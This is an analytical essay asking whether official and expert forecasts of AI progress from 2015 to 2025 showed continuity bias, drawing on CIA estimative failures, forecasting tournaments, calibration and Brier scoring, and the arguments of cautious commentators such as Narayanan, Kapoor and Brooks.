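# Continuity bias in official and expert assessments of AI progress, 2015 to 2025

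## What continuity bias means and how it could be shown

Continuity bias is a systematic tendency to expect the future to resemble the present or recent past more than the evidence warrants. Scholars of intelligence failures have long accused government analysts of it. Critics now accuse the governments, advisory panels and researchers who tried to predict how fast artificial intelligence (AI) would improve of the same bias.

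In October 2016 the White House accepted, in a report on preparing for AI, that machines with the full range of human mental abilities would not arrive "for at least decades". The best-known AI systems of that year each did one thing, such as playing a board game or labelling photographs. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system and an experimental OpenAI model each earned a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, by solving five of its six problems. Both belonged to a family of text systems that people were also using to write software, translate contracts and draft letters.

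The Olympiad result does not yet prove the 2016 statement wrong. The statement was about decades, and only nine years have passed. There is also no agreed test for the full range of human abilities. The officials of 2016 may well have misjudged the decade, but comparing their statement with one later result is not enough to show that they did.

### AI from 2015 to 2025

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo used neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted during training rather than on rules written by a programmer. It had learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, and it could only play Go. Official reports call a system built for one task narrow AI. They use the term general AI for a hypothetical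 system that could do the full range of human cognitive tasks.

In 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design in which each word of a passage can draw directly on every other word. Older designs went word by word during training, but a transformer can process a whole passage at once, which made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text. OpenAI trained such a network, GPT-3, and described it in 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text that people can then use for many tasks, and it had 175 billion weights. A user could show it a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French equivalents, and it would continue the pattern without further training.

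OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a chat interface to a descendant of GPT-3 that the company had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Models of this kind achieved the Olympiad results of 2025.

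ChatGPT's release also illustrates the difference between capability and deployment. Capability is what an AI system can do when somebody tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment is the use of a system in real work, which also depends on reliability, law, cost and organisation. Software developers had been getting similar answers from OpenAI's models for months before November 2022, and the release mostly changed who had access. A forecaster who wrote in 2016 that machines would not draft legal documents by 2025 might have meant that no machine would be able to, or that no law firm would let one. A critic has to know which before marking the forecast wrong.

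Intelligence analysts had faced a similar difficulty long before. Ford (1993), in *Estimative Intelligence*, a history by a retired senior estimator, recalls a paper that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) issued six days before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The paper judged that the northern army could take Seoul but, over the objections of a few junior analysts, did not address whether it intended to.

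### The level, the rate and the kind of technology

"The future will be like the present" can mean several things, and a forecaster may hold one of them without noticing.

The simplest continuity assumption is that AI performance will stay at its current level, which is a no-change forecast. In July 2016 a contest called the Winograd Schema Challenge tested programs on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the program has to work out what "it" refers to. The best program got 58 per cent right, not far above guessing. Anyone who then wrote a five-year plan assuming that computers could not resolve such pronouns was making a no-change forecast. By 2019 the best language models scored about 90 per cent.

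This assumption is easy to miss in ordinary verbs. The newsletter writer pangearesearch notes in *ATS 7* that US Defense Intelligence Agency writing guidance warns analysts against overusing "continues" and "remains". An analyst who writes that an insurgency "remains concentrated in the south" may have checked, or may have copied the sentence from the last report.

Other forecasters extrapolate trends by assuming that change will continue at a constant rate. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many about a year later. Someone who extended that rate would have expected a model with about 20 trillion weights in 2021. But developers did not keep increasing size at that rate. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed GPT-3 on most tests with only 70 billion weights, because DeepMind had trained it on far more text. Relying too heavily on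 the recent past can therefore make a forecast too high. Continuity bias leads to underestimates of AI only when forecasters assume that the present level will persist, or that a rate will stay constant when it is about to rise.

Continuity bias can also affect expectations about the kind of technology that will emerge. After AlphaGo, it was reasonable to expect more specialized systems, such as one for reading scans, another for translation and another for driving, each with its own team and data. A forecaster could have judged the progress of every one of those systems about right and still have missed that a single text predictor would take on dozens of the tasks. This error is hard to measure because the forecast leaves out the question that mattered, so the error never appears as a wrong number.

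### What the CIA learned from its failures

From 1950 the CIA had an Office of National Estimates, which forecast events abroad for the president and his advisers. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who believed that social science could make such forecasts far more accurate, ran it from 1952 to 1967. In *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on Kent's career, Scoblic calls the office's record "decidedly mixed".

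Its most famous miss was a special estimate of 19 September 1962 on the military build-up in Cuba. The analysts judged that the Soviet Union was probably not placing nuclear missiles on the island. They granted that Moscow could gain a good deal by doing so, but thought it would be out of keeping with Soviet practice, since as far as they knew the Soviet Union had never based such missiles outside its own territory. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the launch sites.

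Two decades later the Senior Review Panel, a small group of senior outsiders serving the director of central intelligence, reviewed the judgments that had preceded significant historical failures. Its members were a former ambassador, a retired general, a former assistant secretary of state and a scientist, according to CIA's *Senior Review Panel Review of Estimates* (1984). The panel delivered its report, subtitled *The Hazards of Single-Outcome Forecasting*, on 16 December 1983. Its best-known conclusion was that the analysts' basic problem had been recognising qualitative change, in situations where extrapolating trends and relying on precedent were of little use and could do harm.

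Iran gave the panel a clear example of continuity bias. CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report* (1984), a follow-up memo, describes a draft estimate of 23 August 1978 titled *Iran: Continuity Through 1985*. The draft contained no serious speculation about a future without the Shah's regime. When analysts did consider what would follow the Shah, they were thinking of his death from illness or assassination, and until November they concluded that the monarchy would survive it. On 27 September a CIA team told senators that he would "probably meet the challenge". The agency formally dropped the draft on 1 February 1979, the day Ayatollah Khomeini landed in Tehran.

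By early 1984 the CIA was teaching its staff about continuity bias. *Intelligence Successes and Failures* (1984), the papers for a six-day CIA course, includes a prejudice towards "continuity of trends" in a chart of the obstacles to reading a warning correctly. The instructors also taught a "paradox of expertise", in which the person who knows a country's habits best is at a disadvantage in foreseeing behaviour that breaks them. The students' case studies were Cuba in 1962, the Middle East war of 1973 and Iran.

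It is harder to say how much of this was bias than the course suggested. The Soviet Union worked hard to deceive in 1962. Heitchue (2022) describes how officials carried every message about the deployment by hand and named the operation Anadyr, after a town in the far north-east of Siberia, to suggest an Arctic exercise. The CIA instructors themselves offered another explanation, which they called the paradox of risk. The more outrageous a gamble is, the less anyone expects it, which makes it safer for the gambler. Kent wrote an essay in 1964 defending the analysis behind the estimate. In its memo to the CIA director on Iran, the panel put much of the blame on long-standing ties with Savak, the Shah's secret police. Analysts who get their picture of a country from the ruler's own police may forecast that he will last because their evidence supports that forecast. Better sources would help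 them much more than a lecture on trends.

The wider record has errors in both directions. Ford reports that the estimators at first overestimated how many bombers and strategic missiles the Soviet Union would build, and later underestimated the goals and pace of its strategic weapons programme. He also quotes Senator Frank Church, a critic of the agency, who said in 1975 that the estimates had anticipated every important new Soviet weapons system of the previous 25 years, which is a record of correctly forecasting change. But papers that the CIA declassified in 2001 showed American analysts overestimating Soviet power, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001).

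### Telling bias from bad luck

A collection of forecasting failures cannot show how often no-change forecasts are wrong. Suppose that they come true nine times in ten. A researcher who collects famous surprises will still find a no-change forecast before nearly every one, because an event is a surprise largely when forecasters did not expect it. Sudden wars and government collapses are also a poor sample of analysts' work because, as CIA reviewers acknowledged, they are the hardest events to foresee. Yet senior readers rely on such cases. *On the Accuracy* complains that high-level readers of national estimates tend to judge the whole output by the two or three that make a strong impression on them.

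The remedy is to choose the forecasts before looking at how they turned out. The Senior Review Panel did something like this in a separate exercise. According to the CIA director's letter about it, the members evaluated 46 estimates from the first halves of 1982 and 1983. A fair test of AI forecasts would likewise include every checkable claim in a set of reports, even the unremarkable ones that came true.

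People can also misremember their own forecasts, which makes the problem worse. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA 1999), the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer described experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it was. In one experiment, 119 people estimated the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow. Researchers later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84 per cent remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

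Another experiment is closer to the situation of someone reading a 2016 report today. People read a 150-word account of the struggle between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and judged how likely each of four endings had been. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 per cent. Across six such experiments, knowing the ending roughly doubled the probability people gave it. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the ending did little to reduce this effect.

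In his CIA chapter, Heuer suggests a partial cure, which is to ask whether the opposite outcome would also have looked predictable from the information available at the time. If language models had stopped improving after GPT-3, the caution of 2016 would now look sensible, and many people would say the halt had been predictable.

A forecast must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. Heuer wrote that a past estimate can be checked only if the analyst gave a number and if it is possible to say without argument whether the event occurred. CIA estimates, he added, seldom met these conditions. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, an American general, David Gray, reported that the invasion plan had a "fair chance", by which he meant roughly three in ten. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Gray believed that this imprecise wording had contributed to the blunder. AI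 forecasts are similarly vague when they give no date, or when they refer to "human-level" ability without specifying a test. The White House's "at least decades" implies a date, since no one could call it right before 2036, but it has no agreed test.

One wrong forecast, even a definite one, proves very little. Events that a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance should still happen one time in ten, so a single miss can be bad luck. Bias shows in the direction of the errors over many questions. Suppose forecasters predict the score AI systems will reach on each of ten tests, choosing a figure that the actual score is equally likely to be above or below. If they are unbiased, the chance that all ten figures turn out too low is 1 in 1,024. The chance that eight or more do is about 1 in 18, so that result would only suggest bias.

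This arithmetic depends on the questions being independent, and in AI they often aren't. A single advance such as the transformer raises scores in reading, translation and coding together, so a forecaster who doesn't foresee it will be wrong on all three for the same reason. In the extreme case the ten questions amount to one, and an unbiased forecaster would underestimate all ten about half the time. Showing continuity bias in AI forecasts therefore requires misses spread over different subjects and years.

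### Calibration and the Brier score

When forecasts come as probabilities, there are standard ways to mark them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply: of all the things given a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent occur. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and which forecasting tournaments still use, is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes:

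Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, a cautious forecaster gives AI systems a 20 per cent chance of passing each of five exams by 2025, and they pass four. The penalty is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for each exam passed and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 for the one not passed. The total is 2.60, an average of 0.52 per exam, which is about twice the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent on every exam. The table adds a bolder forecaster facing the same exams, and an enthusiast in a case where systems pass only one of the five.

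| Forecaster | Probability given to each exam | Exams passed | Average forecast minus pass rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 4 of 5 | −60 points | 0.52 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 4 of 5 | −30 points | 0.25 |
| Bold | 70% | 4 of 5 | −10 points | 0.17 |
| Enthusiast | 80% | 1 of 5 | +60 points | 0.52 |

The cautious forecaster and the enthusiast get the same Brier score for opposite mistakes, so a bad score alone is not evidence of continuity bias. Showing the bias requires a gap in the fourth column that stays negative over many separate questions about change.

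Calibration is also an incomplete measure of forecasting skill. In the first world, someone who gave the machines an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the five exams would be perfectly calibrated, but would have no idea which one they would fail. Forecasters call the missing skill discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't.

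Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, applied such measures to 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. They could convert the wording of 2,013 of them into numerical probabilities. Calibration and discrimination were both very good, much better than the Cuba and Iran cases suggest. The fault they found was underconfidence, meaning that the probabilities were too close to 50%. An underconfident forecaster gives likely changes too low a probability and unlikely changes too high a one, whereas a forecaster biased towards the present level would give both too low a probability.

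## The case that assessors expected too little

Most of the evidence that AI forecasters suffered from continuity bias comes from language models. Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker who had spoken with many AI researchers, wrote in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that in 2021 "most people were systematically and severely underestimating progress in language models". She drafted the post with the journalist Kelsey Piper. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a broader claim, that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade".

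The argument is that forecasters repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do with language and reasoning, and that a shared habit of judgment must have caused this. The forecasters had different training and incentives, so neither one profession's ignorance nor one group's self-interest can explain the errors.

### The misses and the people who made them

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI systems would score on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing systems. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from American high-school mathematics contests. The forecasters expected the best system of June 2022 to solve about 13 per cent, but it solved 50 per cent. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, called the progress "much faster than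 predicted".

A larger tournament in 2022 included AI specialists and superforecasters, people chosen for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. According to the organisers' account, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Also in 2022, the research project AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, who expected it to be years before a system could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

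These people had little in common and no obvious shared interest in guessing low. Steinhardt's forecasters were competing for prize money, while most of the researchers in the survey had never staked anything on a forecast. Steinhardt's own group had built the MATH benchmark, and he had expected even slower progress on it than the forecasters did.

### Whether the misses were picked because they were misses

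One objection is that people remember the MATH forecast because it was so wrong. Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute fixed their questions in advance, but later writers can still quote only some of the answers. In Steinhardt's contest, image classifiers' ability to withstand deliberately altered pictures also improved more slowly than the forecasters expected. Cotra reports that researchers in a 2016 AI Impacts survey had expected too little progress in language but too much in robotics and game-playing.

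A better check is to score a whole batch of questions, as Prieto (2023) did in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. If forecasters are unbiased, the true values should fall evenly across the ranges they predicted, with as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth. Prieto found no significant departure from this pattern across the 69 questions.

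The Metaculus forecasts looked balanced overall because forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubted that some of the overestimates had much to do with AI. Some questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month window may depend on conference deadlines. His results therefore support the argument that forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks, which is mostly what its proponents claim, but not AI progress in general.

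Forecasts for 2025 further weaken the case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, helped analyse a survey in which 421 people predicted that year's results. Across five benchmarks, the median forecast was close to the outcome on two, moderately low on one, 20 points too low on one and 7 points too high on one. Most respondents were junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were hardly typical of the people who advise governments. But respondents who expected human-level AI later did about as well as those who expected it soon, so a belief that it was imminent does not explain the forecasts' accuracy.

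### Researchers who changed their minds

Some of the best-known scientists in the field said in 2023 that they had expected too little. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, discussed his departure from Google in a New York Times interview that Fortune (2023) reported on 1 May. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he had once thought language models would be powerful but still "inferior" to people. He had also abandoned his earlier estimate of when machines would become smarter than humans, saying, "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away."

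Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that he used to think human-level AI was a few decades to a century away, but now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. He said that Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates too. His essay the next month, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, puts the new range at 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

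Bengio writes in the essay that when ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures and found incoherent answers, which suggested it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him more than the failures had. Then GPT-4 reasoned visibly better, although its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and the training data. Bengio had argued in his papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that neural networks still lacked, and he had been working for more than two years on a way to supply them. He now began to think the remaining gap might be small.

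Because human-level AI seemed so distant, he had imagined it would use methods quite unlike those of the day, so he had not simply expected the future to resemble the present. He underestimated what the existing methods could do with more computing and data.

Hinton's reasons partly overlapped with these. Bengio reports that Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known. In a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, Hinton argued that digital systems have an advantage over brains because they can pass on what they have learned at enormous speed. Human speech, by comparison, carries about 39 bits a second.

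The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the largest revision. He had thought it would be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind", but by 2023 he was describing his terror at AI's advance, which he compared to an oncoming tsunami. Steinhardt revised his views less, but his new forecasts could be tested. In mid-2022 he published probability ranges for two benchmark scores a year ahead, and the actual scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles, near the middle of his predictions. If a habit of judgment had misled him in 2021, he had corrected it within a year.

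These reversals are weaker evidence of bias than they appear. Nobody can yet check Hinton's estimate of 30 to 50 years, and the shorter estimates could turn out to be less accurate. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were also reacting to mostly the same few systems, so their surprises are not independent. Bengio told the senators of "numerous instances in the past decade" when AI had outpaced expectations, but he did not count the instances when it fell short.

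### From a common error to a shared habit

People can make the same error without sharing a bias if they rely on the same misleading evidence. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) reported that accuracy on its benchmark was rising very slowly as models grew, and that if trends continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms. Outsiders who believed this had good reason to forecast low scores.

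The trend can also change after the forecast. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The acceleration may excuse some of the forecasters who in 2022 thought an Olympiad gold medal unlikely by 2025, but it does not excuse the MATH forecast, which proved wrong two years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

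The tournament that produced the Olympiad forecasts also included questions about climate technology, and there the participants expected too much change. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024. The true figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect the present to continue would have made the superforecasters underestimate carbon capture too, so any habit behind their underestimates of AI progress must be particular to AI. People who believe in such a habit have proposed several causes.

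Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers who study how computers process language had seen so many claimed successes prove false that they had overcorrected for hype and begun to understate what systems could do. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that inserting a distracting sentence into a passage fooled the reading-comprehension systems of the time. By 2019, newer systems made about half as many errors on the same test, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current AI.

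If overcorrection is the cause, assessors should underrate existing systems as well as future ones, and they should become more pessimistic after each disappointment. Bowman's examples support the first prediction, but they come from how researchers cite one another, not from forecasts. Testing the second would require forecasts from the same people before and after a disappointment, which he does not have. He also concedes that extreme scepticism is rational when systems that score well on benchmarks keep failing in practice.

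**Judging a method by its current failures.** Assessors can underestimate a method by relying on old evidence, even without earlier hype. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. Half of them studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018, and the median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. On one version of the ambiguous-pronoun test, BERT did slightly worse than chance while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96 per cent, so a reader of the BERT papers would have wrongly concluded that language models could not do the task.

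An experimenter could isolate this cause by giving the latest results to only half of a group of forecasters. Something close to this happened by accident in the 2025 survey. Its organisers updated the reference score for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, several weeks after the survey opened. Some respondents reasoned from the old figure of 55 per cent when the best system had already reached about 72. The median forecast was still too high, at 88 per cent against an actual 81, so an outdated starting point does not always lead to a low forecast.

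An expert who knows the obstacles in one subfield of AI may not notice that work elsewhere is about to remove them. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active language researchers, about 5 per cent of those eligible, in May and June 2022. A large majority denied that scaling up existing methods could solve practically every important problem in their field. Asked what would drive the next decade's most influential advances, respondents most often chose better formulation of problems and tasks, ahead of more hardware and data.

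A researcher could reject so sweeping a claim about scaling and still expect rapid progress, so the rejection does not by itself show that specialists had a blind spot. A narrow majority also thought that recent large models were significant steps towards general AI. If specialisation were the main cause, generalists should do better than experts. In 2021 the paid forecasters did better than Steinhardt himself at predicting progress on MATH. In the 2022 tournament, however, AI specialists did better than superforecasters. The specialists gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the actual outcomes on four AI tests, and the superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. Neither comparison sorts the experts by subfield, which a proper test would require.

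**Poor intuition for exponential growth.** *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that people underestimate AI because they expect change to be linear. Suppose a capability starts at 1 unit and doubles every seven months. Someone who sees it gain 1 unit in the first seven months, and expects the same gain every seven months, will predict 5 units after 28 months, but it will reach 16. If this is the cause, longer-range forecasts should be less accurate, and people who think in doublings should avoid the error.

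The available evidence is mostly against it. Prieto found that accuracy on the Metaculus questions did not decline as forecasts looked further ahead, although few of the resolved questions looked far ahead. In the 2025 survey, the median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents were right to forecast by multiplying earlier revenue, but they assumed it would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold.

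It is also uncertain whether AI capability grows exponentially. METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, has reported that this length has grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed. They presented this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of their own.

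**Sounding credulous can hurt a scientist professionally.** Bowman notes that reviewers of scientific papers already police exaggerated claims of success, and he urges them to hold negative claims to the same standard. Bengio describes a similar norm among physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent, thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A scientist who shares Fermi's idea of caution will sound sceptical about AI even when privately unsure.

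The evidence suggests that researchers were not lowering their public forecasts to protect their reputations. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to guess how many of their peers believed in scaling, and the guesses were far too high. If many researchers had been hiding their optimism, the guesses would more likely have been too low. Superforecasters, who had no standing in AI research to protect, gave lower probabilities than the specialists did. Many academics also privately told Cotra that GPT-4's programming and reasoning had surprised them, which they would have had little reason to say if they had expected it.

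## The case that cautious forecasts are right on average

A defender of caution can accept all these misses and still say that the forecasters followed the right policy. Most exciting predictions about AI have come true late or not at all, so an assessor who discounts them will usually be right but will occasionally miss a real jump. On this view, the policy that produced the poor forecasts for MATH and the Mathematical Olympiad also led forecasters to ignore a much larger number of bad predictions.

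Suppose enthusiasts make 100 claims that machines will do something within five years, and ten come true. An assessor who gives every claim a 10 per cent chance is calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09. One who believes the enthusiasts and gives every claim a 90 per cent chance gets a worse score of 0.73. The ten successes are not evidence of continuity bias in the cautious assessor, even though they will look like misses, because the assessor expected about ten claims to come true without knowing which.

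The argument therefore depends on how often exciting predictions about AI have really failed.

### Predictions since the 1950s

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The prediction is unusually easy to score because Simon named a test and a date.

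The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, were also too hopeful. They thought ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the proposal was careful and its four organisers were as expert as anyone at the time. One was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and another had designed an IBM computer. Their estimate would have seemed the most reliable one available.

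In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy and described a pattern of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way, and it did. As the argument for caution would predict, he made a more accurate forecast from this pattern than experts made from their knowledge of the machines.

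Dreyfus also claimed that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, and this held for about fifty years. As late as 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had completed any of the Dartmouth tasks, including language. Within five years, programs could resolve most of the ambiguous pronouns in the Winograd test. Dreyfus's pattern had been reliable for decades, but it gave no way to tell when it would stop holding.

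The largest collection of early predictions comes from two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who searched the online literature and found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues measured how widely the dates varied, not whether they were right. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. This pattern appeared among experts, non-experts, and predictions whose dates had already passed.

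A forecast that always puts human-level AI about twenty years away carries very little information, but the review does not show that such forecasts run early. Until human-level AI arrives, the only predictions anyone can prove wrong are those whose dates have passed. A prediction of 2090 might be fifty years too late, and nobody could yet show it. Every provable error would therefore be a date that was too early, even if the predictors had erred equally in both directions.

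Mullins's 2012 review of technology forecasts, which covers more than AI, is cited for the finding that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead rarely beat a coin flip. That finding shows that long-range forecasts are unreliable, but not whether they tend to be too slow or too fast. A coin flip is also an odd standard for judging dates. If a guess within five years counts as a hit, someone choosing at random from a forty-year span will succeed about a quarter of the time, so a forecaster who is right 40 per cent of the time does worse than a coin flip but better than random guessing.

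Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess the predictions in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a famous enthusiast. The results were "surprisingly good", although much worse than Kurzweil's own assessment.

Claims with short deadlines are better evidence for caution because they can be checked. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 Persuasion interview, the host Yascha Mounk recalls a now-famous Silicon Valley figure pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. More recently, Elon Musk said that chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AI systems to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of all code by the end of it. None of these three predictions had come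 true by mid-January 2026, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026). All three men run companies that depend on investors' enthusiasm, which is a further reason to discount their timelines.

### The hype cycle

Many people who discount such claims are thinking of the "hype cycle", a curve of expectations over time that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. Expectations for a new technology rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau as people find out what the technology is good for. If AI is near the peak, an assessor should expect less than the promises in headlines.

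In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks lists technologies that the business press once wrote about constantly, including blockchain, the metaverse, molecular nanotechnology and expert systems (programs meant to capture a specialist's knowledge as rules). He thinks extraordinary hype is far more common than extraordinary technology. He may be right, but he gives no count, and his list of fads was picked in hindsight, which is also the flaw in a list of intelligence failures.

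Brooks's own examples don't all follow Gartner's curve either. Every company formed to build the Hyperloop, a scheme for very fast travel in tubes, has shut down, so the technology had a peak and a trough but no plateau. Linux, an operating system begun in 1991, now runs most of the computers behind internet services and billions of mobile devices, and Brooks describes no crash along the way. Neural networks took about sixty years to develop, and people declared them dead many times. An assessor who sees excitement about a technology today cannot tell from the curve which of these paths it will follow.

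### Rapid progress with slow effects

The best-known current version of the cautious view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label does not mean that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as those did.

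*AI as Normal Technology* argues that a new capability has to pass through several stages before it affects many people. A laboratory develops a method, a company turns it into a product, individuals learn to use it, and then organisations and laws adapt. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software: language models come first, then an AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps with it, and finally extreme personalisation. Each stage can only move so fast, and better models do not remove the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are widely recognised.

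Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology is a forecast about deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they complained that people had come round to their view because they found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. They wrote that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their thesis. They also praised Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 attempt to describe AI up to 2026. They called his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but thought his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction.

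*AI as Normal Technology* therefore does not defend an official who underestimated language models in 2018. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, comes closer to doing so, because his doubts are about capability itself. His March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that neural networks were unreliable and that making them larger might not fix this. His complaint about reliability has held up better than the claim in the title. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and GPT-4, whose reasoning changed Bengio's mind, came out within about a year of the essay.

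Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is harder to refute, partly because they claim less. They call it "almost tautological". When asked what the world will look like in 2027, they say it will be pretty much like 2025. They do make two definite predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human evolution never selected for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes the use of tools, and that a trained team with fairly simple software can already forecast almost as accurately as the data allow.

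They have since qualified the thesis. The 2025 guide applied their reasoning even to AI systems that improve themselves, but in July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that no single laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. With that exception, the framework describes what to expect without a discontinuity and leaves open how likely one is.

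### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he concludes that the predictions "held up pretty well", though overall they were a little too optimistic.

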